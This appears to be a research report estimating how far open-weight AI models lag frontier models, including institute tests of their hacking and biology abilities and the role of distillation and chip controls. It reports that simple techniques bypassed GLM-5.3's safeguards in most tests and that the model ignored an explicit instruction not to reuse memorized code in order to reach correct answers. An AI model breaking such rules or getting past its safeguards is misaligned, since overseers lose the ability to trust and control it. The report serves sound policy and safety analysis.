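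The most likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public tests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out that developers can easily raise a model's public score by training it on exercises that closely mimic the benchmark. They say Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests they selected, but they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real tasks.

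Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured copy may do worse than the original. CAISI avoided this by running DeepSeek V4 Pro itself. OpenAI has had access to problems from FrontierMath, a supposedly private benchmark. Testers tend to try more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a given score early by luck.

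These problems probably don't explain the whole difference of about four months. The private results are also a better guide for restraint commitments, because attackers and AI researchers mostly need models for tasks that aren't in any public test.

### Counting from the day of release

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of the lag, and one of the shortest. It uses an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis to measure, for each major open-weight release, the number of days since a public closed model first matched or exceeded its score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind Claude Fable 5.

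A follower's lag is smallest on the day it releases a model and grows as time passes. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind because 29 more days had passed since its release. The leaders had also improved by then, with Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 368, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 323 for Ergo.

A short time lag can coincide with a wide capability gap. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

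The choice of tests can matter even more than the date. There are three defensible estimates of how far DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, trailed closed models. On Epoch's index, R1 scores above o1-preview, and the first closed model to beat it is the full version of o1, released 34 days before R1. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind, counting from the release of o1-preview. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 did not match o1-preview, and an updated version did so only in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release.

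### Models that leaders have not released

Each of these estimates starts the clock when a closed model becomes public, though its developer may have had it for months. If both developers' delays are known, the lag between finished models is

measured lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release.

Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. They estimate a 114-day delay for Claude Fable 5, assuming that Anthropic finished training the underlying Mythos model in mid-February 2026. Adding this to Ergo's measured lag of 175 days gives 289 days, or more than nine months, minus however long Amazon held Ergo back before releasing it.

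Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of the lag may be too short: leading companies have unreleased models, and open-weight models do worse on private tests. The importance of unreleased models depends on whether leaders stop training or only stop releasing. If they stop training, followers must catch up with the leaders' best internal model, so the months by which it is ahead of released models must be added in full to the measured lag. If leaders keep training but withhold new models, the public frontier stands still and the measured lag becomes misleading. Followers would appear to catch up even if the leaders' private models were pulling further ahead.

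### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap moves in cycles and divide the history of language models into three eras. The first, from 2022 to 2024, was about making models bigger. The second began in September 2024 with o1-preview, which reasoned at length before answering. The third and current era, in which models work as agents on long tasks, began in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5. Each time, a leader pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out how it was done and catch up.

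By one count, open-weight models catch up with frontier models in about half the time in each successive era. They matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, o1-preview after 8.5 months, and Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

Three eras provide only two halvings, and the second depends on the choice of starting model. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5 and did better on the same benchmarks, and an open-weight model took six months to beat GPT-5.2. The measure also compares followers with the model that opened the era, even though leaders keep releasing new ones. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average in the third era, compared with every 120 days in the second. A follower can therefore match the opening model sooner without getting any closer to the current frontier.

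Measured against the current frontier, the lag has not clearly declined since 2024. Epoch's average rose from three months to four, though the difference is small for such a noisy measure. In the crossings on 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. Raschka's release-day figures rise and fall: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This evidence fits a roughly steady lag with large swings better than a closing or widening one.

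Attempts to extrapolate the lag have a poor record. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a line to open models' lag on one index, which reached zero on the date in the title. Doubleword did not take the projection too seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks was flat at just under five months. On the projected date, Raschka found the best open-weight model three months behind.

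Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a newer reason to expect convergence. It uses data from METR, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a human. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, and that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla also observes that the gap resets with every release cycle, which is a good reason to doubt that the rates will hold.

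Because the lag varies, the timing of a commitment matters. Leaders who stop just after a big advance have more time before followers catch up than leaders who stop just after a strong open-weight release, even if the average lag is the same.

### What an average hides

The *International AI Safety Report* puts the lag of open-weight models at less than one year. Nearly every estimate here is consistent with that, but the range is broad enough to include very different situations.

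Followers trail the frontier by different amounts. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Its average lag for open-weight models was shorter, partly because Meta, a US company, published some of the best early ones. By late 2026, however, the best open-weight model from Moonshot, a Chinese company, was about three months ahead of Amazon's. An average lag therefore doesn't show when the first follower with weak safeguards will reach a given capability.

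Closed models can trail by even less. Meta's closed model Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scores 155.11 on Epoch's index, a level Claude Opus 4.6 had passed 62 days earlier. A commitment covering only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have left out a closed competitor two months behind, whatever happened with open-weight models.

The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months in cybersecurity, both longer than the general average. It also lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year, so people with a good home computer can by then use abilities that only companies with data centres had before.

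The table compares the main estimates. "Too short" means that the true lag is probably longer.

| Source | Estimated lag | Date | Method | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 3 months | January 2023 to October 2025 | Daily average on a combined index | Too short: relies heavily on public tests |
| Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule | January to May 2026 | Daily average on a combined index | Too short, especially the 4-month figure |
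| CAISI | 8 months | May 2026 | One model on nine benchmarks, two of them held out | Unclear: half the weight is on three tests, but unreleased models are missing |
| Crossings on 17 benchmarks | 8–10 months (private), 4–6 months (public) | 2026 | Time between first closed and first open-weight model to reach a score | Private figure perhaps too long, public figure too short |
| Doubleword | Just under 5 months | June 2026 | Average over 18 benchmarks | Probably too short: omits unreleased models |
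| Cloutier and colleagues | 4.8 or 6 months | August 2026 | Time to match an early model of the current era | Too short: the frontier has moved on |
| Mozilla | 4.4 months | September 2026 | Trend in the length of tasks completed | Unclear: depends on a fitted trend |
| Raschka | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later | November and December 2026 | Days since a public closed model reached the same score | Too short: best open-weight model, near its release |

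## Tests of dangerous abilities in followers' models

Followers' lag in general ability is only a rough guide to how long restraint by leaders would last. Commitments guard against particular abilities, such as hacking or helping to make a pathogen, and a follower may be closer to the leaders in one of these than overall.

A follower's model can also become dangerous before it catches up with the leaders' models. Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, and the leaders stop at 100. A follower whose model scores 70 and gains five points a month needs six months to catch up, but only two to reach the dangerous level. The further past that level the leaders go before stopping, the less time is left before followers reach it.

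Hacking is the dangerous ability with the best evidence, because government institutes and private researchers have given open-weight and closed models the same tests.

### Hacking tests up to July 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two models that it thought might be the best open-weight models at hacking: GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

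Part of the study used 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 normally take an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

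AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack without help. In "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model at hacking even when it came out. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore longer than the headline range suggests.

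AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has only a few of them. It is also hard to tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to use. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore give DeepSeek V4 Pro about 70 long runs for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs can make up for poor reliability if the model sometimes breaks into the target, but they don't help if it never can.

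AISI warned that its result did not predict what would happen next. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were among the largest advances in hacking ability that the institute had seen. GLM-5.2 had matched models from before that jump, so its score did not indicate when an open-weight model would make a similar one.

The US institute CAISI used different tests and came to a similar view of GLM-5.2. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's hacking ability resembles that of Opus 4.6, from four months earlier, while its overall ability resembles that of GPT-5.2, from six months earlier. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general. Even so, the newest closed models were far ahead of it:

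| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on known flaws) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science) | 74.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

ExploitBench measures how well a model can build exploits, which are programs or inputs that use a flaw to make software do something it shouldn't. It uses 41 flaws from a component of Google's Chrome browser, and models earn partial credit for the stages they reach.

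Later in July, the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). CAISI had put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% two weeks earlier, so differences of two or three points mean little. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an exploit lets the attacker run any program on the target, while the best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

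Kimi K3's average score on "The Last Ones" makes it look safer than it is. It averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, but it finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven runs. An attacker who could make ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, would succeed at least once 65% of the time. However, a real defender might notice the failed attempts, and ten runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

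### GLM-5.3 and the jump of April 2026

Z.ai published the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, in August, after a short delay for safety work. The company had trained it specifically to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 scored below both models on ExploitBench. These results suggest that a follower that concentrates on one dangerous ability can have almost no lag on some tests of it.

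Outside testers found a longer lag. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic analysis, likened GLM-5.3's ability to build complete exploits to that of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview less than five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in how people see GLM-5.3.

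Epoch AI, which has no such stake, combines about fifteen benchmarks into a hacking index, and most of them test exploit building. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count those months back from October, which would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from March or April. Its lag in August would then have been only about five months, close to what Anthropic's comparison implies.

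The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 a harder test, with 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Irregular had first seen a similar progression in GPT-5.2, a model about eight months older.

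Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs examined, the model drew on code it had memorized in training, a problem that affects many hacking tests. Closed models do this too, so it may not distort their comparison with GLM-5.3 much. But it could inflate scores on tests of known flaws in public software, perhaps including CyberGym, and overstate how well models would do on unfamiliar programs.

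Epoch AI ran a more realistic experiment on the "patch gap", the time between a developer publishing a security fix and users receiving it. During this time, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw it repairs. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each new version of the Firefox browser came out. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer.

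GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, for about $1,000 each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The researchers imitated an attacker with little skill or money, but they spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic test environment. An attacker starting from nothing would therefore probably pay more than $1,000 for the first success.

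The six successes were not entirely independent either. The attacks on the most recent versions all needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, fixed after Epoch AI reported it. Similar attacks on Chrome failed despite about $100,000 spent on computing. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

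Anthropic had earlier given Mythos Preview 18 Firefox fixes, and the model built eight working exploits from them. Anthropic counted individual fixes, whereas Epoch AI counted browser versions when it scored GLM-5.3 at six out of six. An attacker needs only one usable way into each version, so GLM-5.3's higher success rate doesn't mean it is better at hacking than Mythos Preview.

By autumn 2026, restraint by leading developers alone could not have kept this kind of attack out of reach of anyone willing to download GLM-5.3. It could still have delayed attacks on harder targets such as Chrome. Ament and colleagues propose remedies that don't depend on anyone's restraint. Software companies can keep fixes private until they are ready to send them to users, and deliver them faster.

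### Biology

The public evidence on biology is much thinner. A realistic test requires a laboratory, trained supervisors and a lot of time, so researchers mostly rely on written questions.

Open-weight models do well on general science tests. GLM-5.2 was within about four percentage points of GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond, and within nine of Mythos Preview on FrontierScience. But both tests mix biology with chemistry and physics, and neither measures whether a model could guide someone through an experiment.

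Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested their ability to work out why an experiment had failed and their tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that written instructions tend to omit. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that the larger model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

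Followers had almost caught up on that test. But the leading models all scored so close together that the test can't show whether one would be much more useful than another for harder work.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological risks. Many analyses of such releases consider the marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to what people can already obtain. Comparable models from DeepSeek and Moonshot were already public, so gpt-oss added little as far as this test could show. But each follower can use this reasoning to justify a model slightly more dangerous than the last. The dangerous abilities available to everyone could then grow a lot without any single release seeming to matter much.

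CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 included a private set of sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them than US models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but useless answer would count against the model's safeguards as much as a dangerous one. The results therefore don't show how much GLM-5.2 could help someone make a weapon.

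The most direct evidence on practical help comes from a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that access to mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. High scores on written questions may therefore exaggerate the danger from untrained people.

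The trial is reassuring only about novices using mid-2025 models. It does not show how much AI would help a trained biologist, and it could have missed a small benefit to novices. Kimi K2.6 has since overtaken GPT-5, so anyone can now download a model that is generally more capable than those the novices probably used.

Leaders are also finding it harder to rule out danger in their own models. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A follower with a similar model would face the same uncertainty.

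### Refusals, monitoring and withdrawal

Most of the hacking scores above measure what a model can do, but the public can't use all of a closed model's abilities. CAISI switched off some of the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability. With those safeguards on, GPT-5.5 might be less useful to an attacker than GLM-5.2, even though it scores nearly twice as high on ExploitBench. The most dangerous model available to someone without special access may already be an open-weight one.

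The tests found few obstacles to using open-weight models for hacking:

| Model | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of 10 exploit-building tasks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Occasionally refused, but complied after a few repeated attempts |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI | Safeguards did not stop it from building exploits or attacking a simulated network |
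| GLM-5.3 | Pogorelec | Refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios |
| GLM-5.3 | Ament and colleagues | No refusals in the browser experiments |
| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues | Simple techniques bypassed safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests |

Fasano and colleagues report that the same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Claude's own developer made this comparison, and other techniques might work better.

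GLM-5.2's results show why refusals are a weak defence against hacking. The model refused requests that sounded criminal, even when CAISI used publicly known tricks to get around its refusals. But it helped with the technical work of an attack because nothing in the request sounded malicious. Defenders make the same requests when they test their own systems, so a model that refused them all would be much less useful for security.

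Some defenders do rely on open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, considers this overstated because attackers such as ransomware gangs can change their methods in a week, while defenders such as hospitals need longer.

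Followers do protect their models against some kinds of attack. GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack in which CAISI tried to hijack it with instructions planted in emails, calendar entries and documents. It resisted tailored attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as US closed models. This resistance protects the model's legitimate users but does not stop an attacker who runs a copy.

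Z.ai told the reporters Baptista and Chen that it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added separate systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training is part of the downloaded model, and users can undo it. CAISI did not test models altered in this way, so misuse is at least as easy as its results indicate.

A developer that controls access may still fail to notice misuse. Ament and colleagues triggered no safeguards at any of the companies whose services they used, including Z.ai. They had described the task as a security exercise, but say their actions were otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's.

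The developer of a closed model can at least respond once it learns of a problem. SecureWorld's *Alert* recounts that in June 2026, after a dispute about a way around its safeguards, Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of a US government demand. Z.ai could withdraw GLM-5.3 only from its own service.

### What the tests leave out

The simulated networks are easier to attack than well-defended real ones. They have no staff looking for intruders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and their designers made sure a route to the target exists. The two institutes therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems if someone directed it to and gave it network access.

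The tests could also underestimate the danger. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, but a criminal group could retrain one for hacking and give it better tools. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This strengthens the case for a safety margin below any capability threshold.

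Hacking and biology tests provide little evidence about loss of control. A model would probably need hacking skills to escape from its developer's computers, but a high score does not show that it would try. The closest evidence comes from Irregular, which explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced code anyway and used it to reach correct answers. This is worrying in a model that is good at hacking, although breaking a rule in a test is very different from resisting human control. Irregular advises organisations to check how reliably such models obey restrictions before giving them more freedom.

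AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. For instance, the results don't show how far followers trail in automated AI research. They also don't cover models that followers keep secret for their own use or their governments' use.

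## Evidence on whether followers would slow down if leaders did

A follower's lag, measured while leaders are advancing, doesn't show whether the follower would slow down if they stopped. The follower may be keeping up through its own ability or because it benefits from the leaders' progress. If the leaders stopped, a follower relying on its own ability would continue at full speed and overtake them, while one that depended on their progress would slow down. In the catch-up formula, *L*/*s*, this dependence determines *s*, the share of its pace that a follower keeps.

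### Training on leaders' outputs

Distillation can start from fairly few of a leader's answers. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual training examples for a model made by Alibaba. They warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Reuters found the case in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, and AsiaOne published the findings in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

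Those involved disagree about how much distillation matters. Amodei wrote in July 2026, in the statement Anthropic published, that it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the US frontier but not level with it. In September, US authorities accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed that, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

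Anthropic, the US government and people who know the Chinese developers all have an interest in the answer. Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese models, the government was tightening its chip controls, and people who know the developers may want them to get credit for their own work.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, calls DeepSeek's use negligible in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects. He estimates that the other two could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (short pieces of text), enough to improve a model noticeably. Still, he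 doubts that distillation was crucial, or that anyone could easily express its benefit in months.

This doubt comes from how developers train reasoning models. A model first learns from worked examples, which a leader's model can supply. It then goes through reinforcement learning, which requires the model to attempt tasks itself and strengthens whatever worked. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that a leader's outputs help most when a follower enters a new field and matter less as reinforcement learning grows.

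Beren (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples. The process was less efficient and the result slightly odd, but it worked. Zyphra distils other companies' models, so Beren has some reason to understate the importance of distillation.

Epoch AI guesses in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that distillation lets a developer reach similar abilities with several times less computing power. That would narrow the roughly tenfold disadvantage many followers face, but not remove it. The evidence is patchy. Ai2's Olmo 3, for example, beat comparable open models after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only part of the method, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on distillation's effect.

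Outsiders disagree about how much distillation contributed to even a single well-known model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build it, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi accepts that Fable probably helped but says distillation far from fully explains the model. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect, since it came out only about five weeks before K3. There is no good public estimate of how much of any follower's progress comes from distillation. Mtslive, who hopes that a slowdown in the US alone would be enough, found little beyond one researcher's rough guess.

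### Ideas, staff and help with coding

Followers can learn from leaders without using their models. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners ran soon after the first showed it was possible. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, it gave only a general description of the design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, which scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. Several developers released reasoning models within months of o1's release, and Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced the idea internally in about two weeks.

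Researchers also carry knowledge between companies when they change jobs, though they move in both directions. According to Epoch AI, a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, so hiring probably helps leaders more than followers now. A long pause in training might reverse that if researchers who wanted to keep building stronger models left for companies that were still training them.

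Some followers use leaders' models to write code and run experiments. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the US and China, says Chinese developers speed up their own AI research this way, but does not estimate by how much. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the gains from using AI in AI research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected them to grow. Followers now have a partial substitute for leaders' models in GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which Cloutier and colleagues consider capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success.

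### What followers do for themselves

Followers have invented new methods. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it processes and generates text. It also developed GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute and scores several answers to the same question against each other. Mtslive notes that US companies have adopted some Chinese techniques. Moonshot built its own software, Mooncake, because it had too few chips. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted by The Decoder, thinks strong research by a small team made up for much of Moonshot's shortage.

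But the biggest changes have come from leaders. Epoch AI credits Google and OpenAI with modern language models, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and reasoning models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 argues that only reasoning models and, more debatably, agents have broken the trend of AI progress in about five years. Both began with a leader's model. DeepSeek's R1 followed the first reasoning model by about four months, and open-weight models took five or six months to match the first good agents.

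Followers have therefore been good at making known kinds of model cheaper, but have not yet started a new era. There have been so few eras that this could be partly luck. It may also be simply because leaders have more computing power for experiments, in which case followers might make the same discoveries later without help.

MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. They would be unlikely to do this if they could simply copy working methods from leaders, which suggests that copying isn't enough even now.

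Followers also learn from each other, and a stop by leaders would not interrupt this. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) attributes a large part of open models' progress to distillation from closed ones, but expects distillation to matter less over time. The same article describes Chinese developers building openly on one another's innovations. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), Lambert says that many Chinese companies took only six months to get near the best open models, and that some started serious work only after DeepSeek's success. American developers borrow too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* recounts that Thinking Machines, a US company, did the initial training of its model independently, then used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning it.

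Good training data may be harder to replace. Interconnected, a blog whose author visited most of the leading Chinese developers, reports no Chinese counterpart to the US firms that pay experts to write and check examples. Independent developers such as Moonshot distil because they lack data, whereas ByteDance and Xiaomi can draw on their other businesses. Interconnected expects the loss of distillation to be a temporary setback, because a data industry is easy to start once it has customers. But one team had tried Chinese data suppliers and found the quality poor, so the setback might still last many months.

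### Chips and money

Chinese followers' most obvious constraint is computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. *2028* cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese developers have made up for part of the shortage by smuggling chips and renting them abroad.

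*2028* suggests that the US might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed these loopholes and curbed distillation. In the paper's other scenario, the US does not act and Chinese models are only a few months behind in 2028. The scenarios are hypothetical, and Anthropic would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends.

The first scenario implies a rough pace for followers. Suppose Chinese developers start six months behind and the lead reaches its new length after two years. If they end up 12 months behind, they have covered 18 months' worth of the leaders' progress in 24 months, which is three quarters of the leaders' pace. If they end up 24 months behind, they have covered only six months' worth, or a quarter of the leaders' pace. These fractions are relative to the leaders' pace, so if leaders sped up, followers could fall this far behind without slowing down.

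The US has since restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced US chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). KIberblick also cites a report by The Information that overseas Nvidia chips were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

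Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot's *s* would fall to 0.5 or less.

That could overstate the slowdown. Moonshot might make a bigger advance with each release, and it also publishes updates between releases, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came less than four months after K3. It also hasn't lost all overseas access. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot is trying to rent more chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. However, a person familiar with its operations said capacity inside China could not fill the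 gap.

The chip rule would slow Moonshot whether or not the leaders stopped, so it is poor evidence that leaders' restraint alone would slow anyone. The rule also doesn't cover followers such as Amazon and Meta, which have plenty of money and can buy US chips legally. If leaders stopped training, these companies might get chips sooner, which could push their *s* above 1.

### When the public frontier stood still

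The 18 months between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1-preview are one rough test of what followers do when leaders stop advancing in public. Cloutier and colleagues describe how the public frontier rose little in that period. OpenAI's releases in between mostly made GPT-4 cheaper and faster.

Open-weight models kept improving. On a combined score that sets the era's best result on each test at 100, Meta's Llama 2 scored 40 in mid-2023 and its Llama 3.1 405B scored 86 a year later. DeepSeek V3 reached 94 in December 2024, close to the 95.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o. While the followers were still behind, they showed no sign of needing the leaders to keep advancing. But they also spent much more over this period, and Llama 3.1 was nearly six times the size of Llama 2, so their progress might have slowed on fixed budgets.

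OpenAI had meanwhile been working on reasoning models, so this was closer to a pause in release than a pause in training. When o1-preview appeared, OpenAI was ahead again. No follower had released a comparable reasoning model first, despite having 18 months to do so, but they may not have been far off. Cloutier and colleagues say that by mid-2024 every major developer was publishing research on the underlying idea of giving models more computing time to answer.

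This episode suggests that followers can keep close to their usual pace while catching up to a level they have already seen, but take longer to go beyond it, though one case can't show how much longer.

### Pausing release and pausing training

Models that leaders have already released would remain available during a stop, unless leaders withdrew them. A follower could keep distilling from the best one until it had nearly caught up. Dependence on distillation would therefore slow a follower mainly after it reached the public frontier.

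Suppose the leaders' best public model is four months ahead of a follower, and their best internal model is another four months ahead. The follower catches up to the public model at full pace, then continues at half pace because it has no public model to learn from. It needs 4 + 8 = 12 months to match the internal model, so *s* is two thirds over the whole distance. If it manages only a quarter of its full pace after matching the public model, it needs 4 + 16 = 20 months and *s* is 0.4.

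If leaders pause only their releases, knowledge can still leak from their continuing research, but followers lose access to newer models to learn from. That loss may be modest. Lambert reports that the strongest model is often not the best one to learn from. Smaller, older models sometimes work better.

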